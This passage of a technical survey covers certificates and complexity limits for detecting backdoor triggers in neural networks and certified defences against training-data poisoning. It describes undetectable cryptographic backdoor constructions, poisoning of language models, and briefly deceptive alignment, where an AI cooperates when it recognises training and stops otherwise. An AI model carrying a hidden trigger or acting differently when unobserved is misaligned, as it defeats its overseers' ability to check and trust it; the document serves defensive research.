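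Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, used this idea in what they describe as the first certificate of its kind. Their method has two steps:

1. For each image and each rival class, bound propagation gives a linear lower limit on the correct class's lead, a · δ + b. The perturbation δ is the only variable.
2. A mixed-integer program looks for the one δ, within ε, that leaves the fewest images with all their limits above zero. That number is the certified accuracy.

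The program needs integer variables only for images and classes, not for neurons, so its size does not depend on the size of the network. The table shows certified accuracy when each image has its own perturbation and when all images share one, averaged over three sets of 100 images. The digit networks were trained in the ordinary way, and the CIFAR-10 networks were trained adversarially.

| Network | ε | Separate perturbations | Shared perturbation |
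|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small CNN | 8/255 | 52.3% | 63.3% |
| Digits, four-layer CNN | 8/255 | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| Digits, large CNN | 6/255 | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-2B | 3/255 | 28.7% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-4B | 1/255 | 51.0% | 54.7% |

Accounting for the shared perturbation helps, but less for larger networks. For ResNet-4B at 3/255, both methods certified nothing. As with Pham and Sun's test, a result for a sample of images can extend to the whole population with some probability of error. For the four-layer digit network at 6/255, 1,000 images were enough to conclude with 90% confidence that accuracy stays above 84.73% under any shared perturbation.

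As with local robustness, an ordinary patch trigger lies far outside the small changes these certificates cover. Zeng and colleagues tested two backdoors. The first used a faint pattern that altered pixels by at most 5/255. The backdoored network's certified accuracy dropped sharply before ε reached 5/255, while a clean network's did not. The second used an ordinary full-strength patch, which corresponds to ε = 255/255. The certificate is useless for any network at that ε, and the backdoored and clean networks looked the same.

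One way to look for patch triggers is to retrain a network adversarially on the suspect data and compute certified accuracy for each class. In the reported experiments, the target class had an unusually high value, apparently because adversarial training makes the network rely on the trigger. The comparison needs the training data. It is a heuristic, even though it uses certified values, because it assumes that the pattern holds for other attacks.

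### Later verifiers for several inputs at once

Verifiers that reason about several inputs together have since become more precise. Zeng and colleagues' method adds the same δ to every image but computes each image's bounds separately. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) adjusts the bounds for all the images jointly. It assigns the images' margins weights that add up to 1 and tries to prove that the weighted sum stays positive for every δ. If it succeeds, the margins cannot all be negative, so no δ fools the network on the whole group. In the example with inputs 0.3 and 0.7, equal weights give ½(0.1 + δ) + ½(0.1 − δ) = 0.1 for every δ, so no δ fools the network on both inputs.

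Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, add branch and bound, splitting ReLU units in two ways. Splitting all the images' units jointly gives the tightest bounds, but the number of cases multiplies with each image. With time for 1,000 cases and three images, each image gets only about 10 cases of its own, because 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. Splitting each image separately allows about 333 cases per image but uses the connection between images only at the start. RABBit runs both and combines the results in a final mixed-integer program. Suresh and colleagues report more precise results than either earlier joint methods or α,β-CROWN, which treats the images independently.

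Developers can also train networks to resist a shared perturbation. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) presents a training method aimed at certified accuracy under such a perturbation, and the researchers believe it is the first method with this aim. Training against known attacks gives higher ordinary accuracy, but verifiers can certify little of it.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, verify global robustness, which requires that

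|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ for all inputs x and x′ within ε of each other,

where δ is now a limit on the change in an output score. Their tool, SABRE, tracks the difference between the two copies of each neuron and splits on whether that difference is positive or negative. On 817 problems, including digit, traffic-sign, CIFAR-10 and aircraft networks, it solved more instances than the methods they compared it with.

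Global robustness applies across the whole input space, but it does not rule out triggers. In the example network, changing every feature by at most 0.1 changes the margin by at most 0.4, whatever the starting point. The network is therefore globally robust for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, yet x3 = 1 still forces class A. Raising x3 from 0 to 1 takes ten steps of 0.1, each of which changes the margin by no more than 0.4.

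### Triggers that escape these checks

Both trigger verifiers assume one fixed patch, at one location, that works on images of any class. An attacker can violate this assumption in several ways, some of which are easy to handle. If a user suspects an irregularly shaped trigger, Pham and Sun suggest verifying a square large enough to contain it, although the bounds loosen as the square grows and the verifier may return "unknown".

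A trigger may also work on only one class, for example by letting one employee pass as the manager while leaving everyone else's photographs unaffected. A random set of five images will almost always include someone else, so nearly every set passes the joint check and the test misses the backdoor. Drawing all the images from one class at a time solves this, but requires a separate test for each pair of source and target classes.

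Triggers that depend on the image are harder to check for. If the attacker blends a pattern into the image, the verifier can include the blending in its constraints if the user knows the mixing weight. A trigger that imitates a reflection in a window appears in a different place in each photograph and covers so much of it that bound propagation gives loose results. Pham and Sun point out that researchers have not yet clearly defined verification for triggers of this type in general. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) similarly notes that certified robustness does not protect against semantic or physical backdoors. A semantic trigger is a feature of the scene itself, so the attacker may not need to alter any pixels.

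A backdoor can also require several partial triggers together, in different parts of the input or the network. A search limited to one small square misses these backdoors, as does the formal verification approach that Childress and colleagues describe, which checks only inputs almost identical to a clean one. Some backdoors need no trigger in the input. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) constructs networks whose hidden behaviour depends only on the computing environment, such as the numerical precision of the machine.

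*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a construction by Goldwasser and colleagues in which an attacker with a secret key can turn any input x into a slightly different x′ that changes the output. The change can differ for each input, so a verifier may have no common patch to find. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a stronger result for certain training methods. The weights with and without the backdoor follow nearly the same probability distribution, so even a verifier with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart.

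## How hard it is to rule out a backdoor

The trigger checks described above took hours on networks with at most 250 hidden neurons. Better bounds and faster solvers would shorten that time, but part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Complexity theorists study that part by asking how fast any algorithm's running time must grow with the size of the network.

### "There exists", "for all", and both together

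In this theory, an algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes/no questions of the form "does there exist...?" for which every "yes" has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. "Is there an input in this box that the network assigns to class B?" is in NP because such an input is itself the proof, and anyone can check it by running the network.

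Local robustness is a "for all" question because every input in the box must keep its class. One counterexample proves that the answer is "no", but proving a "yes" may take a case analysis of exponential length. Questions whose "no" answers have short proofs form the class co-NP.

Trigger detection combines the two forms. The question is whether there exists a patch such that, for all inputs carrying it, the network outputs the target class. Even when the patch is known, confirming that it always works takes a full verification query. Questions of this form make up Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Each further level adds another switch between "there exists" and "for all". Most computer scientists believe that every level contains questions harder than any in the level below, although nobody has proved it.

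A question is complete for a class if it is in the class and an efficient algorithm can translate each other question in the class into it, so it is as hard as any of them. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) classifies questions about explanations for ReLU networks with yes/no inputs. Adrian Wurm's *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (September 2026) covers verification and triggers.

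| Question about a ReLU network | Form | Complete for |
|---|---|---|
| Can any input in a set produce a given output? | there exists | NP |
| Can changing at most k features alter this decision? | there exists | NP |
| Does a property such as robustness hold for every input in a set? | for all | co-NP |
| Do two networks agree on every input? | for all | co-NP |
| Is this set of features a sufficient explanation? | for all | co-NP |
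| Is there a sufficient explanation with at most k features? | there exists, such that for all | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Is there a trigger with values from a finite list? | there exists, such that for all | Σ₂ᵖ |

These results explain why a minimum explanation is harder to find than a minimal one. The deletion algorithm solves one co-NP problem per feature, whereas a search for a minimum explanation has to choose among exponentially many sets, and checking each set is a co-NP problem. The difficulty also depends on the type of model. For a decision tree, an efficient algorithm can check whether a set is sufficient, but finding a minimum explanation is still NP-hard, as *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports. For a single linear unit, even a minimum explanation can be found in polynomial time.

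Finding the smallest explanation of all decisions at once is easier, in this sense, than finding the smallest explanation of one. A global explanation is a set of features that is sufficient at every input, and *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows that deciding whether one exists within a given size is only co-NP-complete. The smallest global explanation contains exactly the features that can alter some decision when changed alone, so a verifier can test the features one at a time. In the example network, all three features qualify, so the global explanation is correct but uninformative.

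A known trigger is also easier to deal with than an unknown one. It can be stated as a rule about the whole network, such as "x3 = 1 forces class A". Wurm (2025) showed in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that most questions about such rules are co-NP-complete, including whether a rule holds for a ReLU network.

### Why trigger detection belongs to the second level

In the version of the problem that Wurm studies, the user knows the location of the patch and the target class, and each patch value comes from a finite list. He proves that deciding whether a trigger exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ by translating a logic problem, already known to be complete for that class, into a question about a network:

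1. Take a list of m clauses over yes/no variables. Each clause is an "or" of up to three variables or their negations. Divide the variables into two groups, u and v. The logic problem is whether some setting of the u variables makes it impossible to satisfy all m clauses, whatever the v variables are.
2. Build a ReLU network that has one input per variable and counts the satisfied clauses. Use this count as the score of one class, and give the target class the constant score m − ½.
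3. Let the patch cover the u inputs, with 0 and 1 as the permitted values.

The network outputs the target class exactly when at least one clause is false. A patch that forces the target class on every input is therefore a setting of the u variables that makes the clauses impossible to satisfy together.

For example, suppose the two clauses are "u or v" and "u or not-v", so the target class scores 1.5. If u = 0, the clauses reduce to "v" and "not-v", which cannot both hold. The count is then at most 1, which is below 1.5, so u = 0 is a trigger. If u = 1, both clauses hold and the count is 2, so u = 1 is not a trigger. The input v can take any real value, but Wurm designed the network so that an intermediate value never satisfies more clauses than rounding it to 0 or 1 would.

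This means that polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier cannot settle every trigger question unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The verifier answers co-NP questions, so if those calls were enough, every problem in the second level of the hierarchy could be solved with polynomially many NP queries, and all the higher levels would collapse into the second. A trigger detector restricted to such calls must either make exponentially many of them on some networks or search for candidate patches heuristically, as Neural Cleanse does.

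Wurm describes the problem as essentially the one that Pham and Sun's method addresses, but their joint check only looks for a patch that works on a fixed list of images. A user can confirm such a patch by running the network once per image, so deciding whether one exists is in NP, and ruling out every patch is a co-NP question like robustness. Trigger detection reaches the second level of the polynomial hierarchy when the trigger has to work on every input in a region.

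The theorem also allows the patch to grow with the network. If the patch has a fixed size, such as nine pixels, the number of candidates is also fixed. Trying each one with a single query then formally takes polynomially many queries, even though there are far too many candidates to try in practice.

### Continuous pixel values and false triggers

Gradient-based searches usually treat each pixel of the patch as a continuous value. This changes the problem, for example when the only clause is "u or not-u". If u is 0 or 1, the clause holds, so the count is 1, the target class scores only ½, and there is no trigger. However, the network represents "u" by a value that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from ½ to 1, and "not-u" by one that falls from 1 to 0 as the input goes from 0 to ½. At u = ½ both values are 0, so the clause fails and the target class wins. A continuous search would therefore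 report a trigger that cannot occur in an image with only black and white pixels.

Wurm suggests this may explain why gradient-based tools reconstruct triggers that nobody planted, but it can only be part of the explanation. *TABOR* (2019) describes one reconstructed patch that had the size and shape of a planted trigger but was in the wrong part of the image, and attributes it to a naturally existing backdoor. VPN and the method of Pham and Sun also found patches in clean networks that worked when stamped on real images.

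The effect also depends on how coarse the permitted values are. With 256 grey levels, a pixel can take the value 128/255, at which the count in this example is about 0.004. The network still outputs the target class, so the trigger is real. A user can check whether a reconstructed patch is a real trigger by rounding it to permitted values and running the network.

Wurm proves that the continuous problem is in Σ₂ᵖ but leaves open whether it is complete for that class. His translation cannot prove completeness, because the attacker can use the value ½ instead of choosing true or false. Gradient-based tools may therefore be solving an easier problem than the one users care about.

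### When an explanation is also a trigger

Minimum explanations and triggers are linked by their definitions as well as by a shared complexity class. A perfect trigger is a sufficient explanation of every input that contains it. Conversely, if a set of features S is sufficient at x over the full input range, every input with the same values on S gets the same class as x, so those values are a perfect trigger for that class. This link comes from comparing the definition of a sufficient explanation that Barceló and colleagues use with Wurm's definition of a trigger, not from a theorem in either paper.

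An algorithm that searches for an explanation takes the values from the input and chooses the features, whereas an algorithm for Wurm's problem takes the location from the user and chooses the values.

At (0,0,1), the example network outputs A, and {x3} is sufficient because x3 = 1 forces class A. Every explanation must include x3, because changing it to 0 changes the output to B. The deletion algorithm therefore returns {x3} whatever order it tests the features in, whereas at (1,1,1) some orders give an explanation without x3. Explanations are more likely to expose a trigger when the input contains no other evidence for the target class.

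An unusually small explanation over the full range deserves investigation. Such explanations averaged about 500 pixels in Ignatiev and colleagues' digit networks, so one with nine would stand out. It would prove that anyone able to set those nine pixels controls the output, but, like any trigger that a search finds, it could have arisen without anybody planting it.

Large explanations do not prove that a network is safe, because explanations of clean inputs need not involve the trigger. For example, the only minimal explanation at (1,1,0) is {x1, x2}. The link between explanations and backdoors also does not hold for explanations over a small perturbation domain, because they guarantee the class only for nearby inputs.

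A trigger that works only some of the time corresponds to a probabilistic explanation. If S is sufficient with probability 0.9 when the features vary independently, then stamping its values on random inputs produces the class 90% of the time, which is the attack success rate for that distribution. Calculating this rate exactly requires counting inputs, which Barceló and colleagues show is complete for #P, a class of counting problems that theorists believe to be harder than Σ₂ᵖ. But a user can estimate the rate for a known patch by sampling, so the main obstacle in practice is finding the patch.

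### Worst-case hardness and hidden backdoors

Wurm's theorem is a worst-case result. Unless the hierarchy collapses, any check of the restricted kind fails on some networks, but those networks may be very different from the ones suppliers train. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a different kind of limit. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoors it constructs, described above.

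The cryptographic result is about the average case, because detection fails on typical networks from such an attacker, not only on rare hard ones. But it applies only to backdoors planted in particular ways. Wurm points out that neither result implies the other. A problem that is complete for Σ₂ᵖ can have many easy instances, and the existence of undetectable backdoors does not determine how hard detection is in the worst case.

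Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that ordinary data poisoning cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. Suppose the training procedure is public and the attacker influences it only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model then has to learn from those labels which inputs carry the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to get an equally accurate trigger detector. If the trigger rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training fails too.

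Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attack's success rate and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule was learnable, but both stayed at chance when recovering the rule meant solving a hard cryptographic problem.

The argument does not cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the randomness used in training or optimise the poisoned inputs themselves. The defender also needs example inputs that contain the trigger. Kaneko suggests these could come from red teaming or incident analysis, but a user inspecting a newly delivered network will usually have none.

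### A game between attacker and defender

A user who cannot certify a network in advance may still be able to reject suspicious inputs as they arrive. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this task as a game. It uses a fixed class of yes/no functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, and has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution over inputs and an original function f from the class.
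2. A random draw from that distribution selects one input, x*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*, and has to decide which.

The defender sees a full description of the function and can draw more random inputs, but has no clean copy of f for comparison.

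The defender's chances depend on whether the attacker has to choose f before seeing x*. Consider the class of functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else, with all inputs equally likely. If the attacker saw x* first, they could choose an f that outputs 1 at x* and an f* that outputs 1 at another random input. Whether or not the function had a backdoor, the defender would then receive a function with a randomly placed 1 and an unrelated random input, and could only guess. Under the actual rules, the attacker chooses f first, so f almost certainly outputs 0 at x*, and f* must output 1 there. The defender can then win nearly every time by rejecting any input on which the function outputs 1.

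*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) notes that these rules help both sides, since the attacker controls the distribution but cannot influence the trigger. In a typical patch attack, by contrast, the attacker picks a convenient pattern and stamps it on many images, so a guarantee for the defender in this game does not directly apply to patch attacks.

*When the defender wins.* With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. This is the size d of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is

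max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". The defender almost always wins if ε is far below 1/d.

The defender wins by predicting what the original function, f, would have output on the suspicious input. The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the function received, f*, and uses them to predict the label of the suspicious input. After repeating this with fresh samples, the defender rejects the input if most of the predictions differ from the output of f*. Each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input on which f and f* differ, so most of the predictions rely only on labels that f would also have produced. With d = 10 and ε = 1/100,000, each sample contains about 20,000 inputs, and with enough repetitions the defender wins at least 99.8% of the time.

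If ε is about 1/d or larger, the attacker can use d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker labels them at random and flips only the trigger's label. The other labels contain no information about the flipped one, so the defender can only guess. The VC dimension d of neural networks grows with the number of parameters, so for a large network the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

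This prediction method takes exponential time, so an efficient defender needs a faster one. A class of functions is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labelled examples to produce, with high probability, a function that is right on nearly all inputs. Such an algorithm can replace the slow predictor, so every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

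An efficiently defendable class of functions need not be efficiently learnable. One example is an artificial class of random functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find a backdoored function f* close enough to the original function f, and the defender wins by default. Christiano and colleagues have not found a natural example.

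Under cryptographic assumptions, the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable, because an attacker can obfuscate a circuit so thoroughly that an efficient defender does essentially no better than guessing. Any Boolean circuit has an equivalent ReLU network, as *Local vs. Global Interpretability* notes, so the same limit should apply to ReLU networks as a class. This is also an average-case result about deliberately obfuscated functions, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction.

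### Defences that inspect the computation

For decision trees, the defender needs neither learning nor extra samples. A tree tests one yes/no feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction 2^(−k) of them reaches each leaf at depth k. Suppose x* reaches a leaf at depth j in f and one at depth k in f*. The two functions disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, and these make up at least 2^(−(j+k)) of all inputs. That fraction cannot exceed ε, so at least one of the leaves must be deep. A randomly drawn trigger rarely reaches a deep leaf in f, so the deep leaf is almost always in f*.

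For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, the defender can reject every input that reaches depth 20 or more. A random input reaches that depth with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. If the trigger's leaf in f has depth less than 20, its leaf in f* must have depth greater than 20, so the defender catches the trigger.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computed its output. Run-time monitors that look for unusual patterns of neurons follow a similar idea, but such checks can fail. For example, Thomas Read constructed a Boolean formula that differs from a simpler one on a single input, the trigger. Every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of values on at least one in eight random inputs, so the trigger doesn't give any gate an unusual combination. Rewriting the formula into an equivalent form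 can expose the difference, but Christiano and colleagues leave a general defence of this kind to future work.

Christiano and colleagues are interested in mechanistic defences because of an analogy with deceptive alignment, in which an AI system might cooperate when it recognises that it is in training and stop cooperating otherwise. The trigger in that case is not chosen at random, so the guarantees of the game do not apply. The voting strategy is also unconvincing there because it relies on learning, and a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive system. A mechanistic defence might instead detect the part of the computation that recognises training, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledge having few examples of such defences.

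## Training and prediction methods that limit the effect of poisoned data

A developer who controls training can limit how much poisoned examples matter without first finding out whether there are any. The guarantee concerns a single prediction: this input would have received the same class even if an attacker had altered up to r training examples. Let A(D, x) be the class that a model trained on dataset D assigns to input x. The prediction is certified up to r if

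A(D′, x) = A(D, x) for every dataset D′ that differs from D in at most r examples.

This certificate compares the models that different datasets would produce, and only on the input x, whereas checks of an already trained network are meant to show that one fixed set of weights has no trigger. A user who downloads a finished network cannot obtain the certificate, because it requires control of the training. It also does not cover attackers who edit the weights.

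Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022) point out in *BagFlip* that the certificate also applies when D may already contain poison. It then shows that training on the clean version would have given the same prediction, provided the two differ in at most r examples. Trying every possible D′ is infeasible. With 1,000 training examples and r = 10, there can be more than 10³⁰ of them.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker also stamps the trigger on the test input, so there are two possible guarantees. The weaker one is that the poisoned model gives the stamped input the same class as a clean model would. The stronger one is that the poisoned model gives the stamped input the class that a clean model would give the unstamped input. The weaker guarantee can hold even when the stamp causes a misclassification, because some patches fool networks that nobody has poisoned.

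Researchers report results as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certificate covering attacks of a stated size. No attack of that size can reduce accuracy on the test set below this figure.

### Partition aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain a certificate by making sure that each training example can influence only one vote:

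1. Compute a number from each training example, such as the sum of its pixel values, and use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train one model on each part, with the examples in a fixed order and a fixed random seed.
3. Run all k models on the test input and return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one with the smaller index in the list of classes.

Step 1 must assign each example to a part based only on the example itself, so that adding or deleting one example does not move any others. Because the order and seed are fixed, training again on an unchanged part produces exactly the same model.

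Suppose 50 models vote 31 to 19 for class c over class c′. Adding or deleting a training example changes one part and therefore at most one model. At worst, that model switches from c to c′, which reduces the gap of 12 votes by 2. After five such changes, c still leads by 26 to 24. After six, the vote is tied at 25 each. If c has the smaller index, it wins the tie and the prediction is certified for six changes. Otherwise it is certified for five. In general, the certified number is

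⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + t_c′)) / 2⌋,

where n_c is the number of votes for c, t_c′ is 1 if c′ has a smaller index than c and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered image may be assigned to a different part. The guarantee for the 31 to 19 vote therefore holds for up to three altered images if c wins ties and up to two if it does not. The calculation already assumes that an attacker who knows the assignment rule could direct each poisoned image to a different part.

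The proof relies only on counting votes, so it holds for models of any size. In the results below, the median certificate is the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%. The total time is the training time per model on one graphics processor, multiplied by the number of models.

| Images | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model | Median certificate | Total time |
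|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 76.97% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 49.54% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 56.39% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 35.17% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 73.94% | 20 | 2.2 hours |

No certificate can exceed k/2, where k is the number of models, so a large certificate requires many models. But adding models leaves less training data for each one. With 3,000 models, each digit classifier learns from about 20 images, which is enough for a useful vote. For photographs, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 lowers both the accuracy and the median certificate.

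The digit certificate covers 254 altered images out of 60,000, and the photograph certificate covers only four out of 50,000. In the experiments described earlier, Pham and Sun stamped their trigger on 20% of the training images, far more than either certificate covers.

Partition aggregation gives the weaker backdoor guarantee. The theorem holds for any test input, including one stamped with a trigger of any size, but it compares the models' outputs on that same stamped input. Zhang and colleagues use the stronger definition, so they class the method as a defence only against attacks without triggers.

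Levine and Feizi also designed a version for attackers who change labels but not images. Each model learns from all the images but uses only the labels from its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models together reached 89.02% accuracy, with a median certificate of 392 changed labels. Ordinary backdoor attacks also alter images, so this certificate does not apply to them.

### Adding noise to the training data

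Randomized smoothing began as a defence against small changes to test inputs. It runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common output. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) applies it to training and prediction together. The method adds random noise to the training images, the training labels and the test image, trains a model on each noisy dataset, and returns the class that most of the models predict.

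The certificate follows from a worst-case calculation. Suppose every pixel is black or white, there are two classes, and the noise leaves each pixel unchanged with probability 0.9. If the attacker flips one pixel, the share of noisy copies that show its original value falls from 90% to 10%.

If class y won 95% of the runs before the attack, the worst case is that it won every run showing the original value and half of the others. After the attack, the first group makes up 10% of the runs and half of the second group makes up 45%, so class y still wins at least 55%, and the prediction is certified for one changed pixel. The general form of this argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result about the best way to distinguish two probability distributions.

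The share of runs that must predict y rises quickly with the number of changed pixels, from 94.4% for one to 99.4% for two and 99.93% for three. The last figure is slightly higher than can be established with 99.9% confidence, even when all 10,000 models predict y.

Wang and colleagues used this noise level and 10,000 models to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, with 100 training images. They certified 36% of test images against an attacker who changes a total of two values among the pixels and labels of all the training images and the pixels of the test image. A 3 × 3 trigger can change nine pixels in every image that carries it, so this certificate does not cover even one such image. Wang and colleagues conclude that existing smoothing methods have limited effectiveness against backdoors.

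Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, use Gaussian noise, which suits triggers that change many pixels slightly. They add it to every training image and train one model per noisy dataset. If an attacker adds a pattern δ to r training images, the prediction is certified when

‖δ‖ < (σ / (2√r)) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The winning class gets at least a share p_A of the votes, and the runner-up gets at most p_B. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.64/√r, so the guarantee covers a pattern with ‖δ‖ = 0.1 in up to 41 images.

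If pixel values range from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white creates a pattern of size 1, and a white 3 × 3 square on a black background has size 3. The certificate in this example covers neither pattern, even if it appears in only one training image. RAB also gives only the weaker backdoor guarantee. The clean dataset in its comparison has the original images but keeps any labels the attacker changed.

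Weber and colleagues tested RAB with patterns of size 0.1, counting only the stamped test images that fooled an undefended model. Using 1,000 models, they certified 23–25% of these images for digits and CIFAR-10. They certified 9–16% for ImageNette, a set of higher-resolution photographs, using 200 models. RAB classified about 40% of the digit images correctly, whether or not it could certify them. Activation clustering, a defence that removes suspicious training examples but gives no proof, reached 57–64%. On CIFAR-10, RAB reached 43%, compared with at most 31% for the defences that give no proof.

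### Sampling the data as well as adding noise

Both methods above train every model on the whole dataset, so the noise has to mask all the poisoned examples at once. Bagging avoids this by training each model on a small random sample, or bag. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) derives a certificate from bagging alone.

For example, suppose an attacker alters 130 of 13,007 training images and each bag contains 30 images drawn at random. About 74% of the bags then contain no altered image, and the models trained on them are unaffected. In the worst case, the attacker controls the votes of the other 26%, so in a two-class task, a class that wins more than 76% of the vote keeps its majority. This argument does not cover changes to the test input.

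BagFlip combines bagging with noise. Each model trains on a random bag with randomly flipped features, and labels if necessary, and it receives a noisy copy of the test input. The attacker may change up to s features in each poisoned example and in the test input. Zhang and colleagues repeat the worst-case calculation above with more groups, sorting the possible noisy bags by how many altered examples they contain and by how much closer they are to the clean data than to the poisoned data. A binary search then finds the largest r for which the original class is still predicted in more than half the runs.

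Zhang and colleagues report that, on images and malware, BagFlip was more effective than earlier certified defences against backdoor attacks, and comparable or better against attacks without a trigger. However, its noise requires features and labels to have the same number of possible values, so it cannot certify predictions against attacks that change labels in a ten-class task with black-and-white pixels.

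Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, remove that restriction and allow other kinds of noise, including Gaussian noise. For an attacker who changes each poisoned image by at most ε and the test image by at most ε_t, they limit the effect on the vote by

the sum over s of P(s) · δ(√(s·ε² + ε_t²) / σ).

P(s) is the probability that a bag contains s poisoned images. δ measures how easily one can distinguish two Gaussian distributions whose centres are the given number of standard deviations apart. RAB's noise must mask all 130 altered images in the example above, but a bag of 30 contains 0.3 of them on average.

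In Rose and Oprea's test on images of 1s and 7s, the attacker could change the test image and 2% of the training images, each by a pattern of size at most 1. Their method certified more than 45% of the test images, while RAB certified almost none once more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned. However, unlike in the standard backdoor attack, the attacker in this test did not change the labels.

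Adding noise quickly loses its advantage as triggers become more visible. In a test on all ten digits with unchanged test images, it gave much larger certificates than bagging alone when the attacker was limited to patterns of size 1, but nearly equal ones at size 2. Label noise improved on plain bagging only in two-class tasks, probably because the label is a model's only indication of the right answer.

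*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) reaches joint guarantees by another route. Differential privacy limits how much a small change to the training data can alter the results of a randomised procedure. If a class wins with probability p, then after the change it still wins with probability at least

e^(−ε) · (p − δ),

where ε and δ are now the privacy parameters for a change of that size. With p = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01 this is 0.54, enough for a majority. The method tracks the whole range of valid (ε, δ) pairs for training and prediction separately and then combines them. It works with partition aggregation plus noise on the test input, and with DP-SGD, a standard private training algorithm that adds noise to each weight update.

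### The cost in accuracy

In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun object that certifying robustness through smoothing has "a huge cost in terms of model accuracy". Their own method checks an existing network, so it leaves accuracy unchanged.

RAB reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 92.7% to 92.6% for digits, from 59.9% to 56.7% for CIFAR-10 with a one-pixel trigger, and by at most three percentage points for ImageNette. But Weber and colleagues started from pretrained models and used mild noise, so they could certify only faint triggers. According to Rose and Oprea, RAB would need so much noise to match their certificates that its predictions would become useless.

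Partition aggregation keeps high accuracy on digits but reaches only 70% on CIFAR-10, with a median certificate of nine inserted or deleted training images. The version that defends against changed labels reaches 90.89% on CIFAR-10 with the same number of models, so most of the lost accuracy comes from training each model on too few images. The objection therefore still holds for photographs when an attacker can alter the images.

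The table compares the methods that train many models. "Weaker" and "stronger" refer to the two backdoor guarantees. The smoothing certificates hold with 99.9% confidence where a figure is given.

| Method | Attack covered | Guarantee | Dataset | Certified accuracy | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition aggregation | 509 insertions or deletions | weaker, exact | digits | 50% | 3,000 |
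| Partition aggregation | 9 insertions or deletions | weaker, exact | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 50 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 changed pixels or labels in total | stronger, 99.9% | 1s and 7s, 100 training images | 36% | 10,000 |
| RAB | faint pattern, size 0.1 | weaker, 99.9% | CIFAR-10 | 24–25% of successful attacks | 1,000 |
| BagFlip | s changed features per example, also in the test input | stronger, probabilistic | images, malware | above earlier backdoor certificates | one per random bag |
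| Rose and Oprea | 2% of training images and the test image, size 1 | stronger, 99.9% | 1s and 7s | over 45% | 10,000 |

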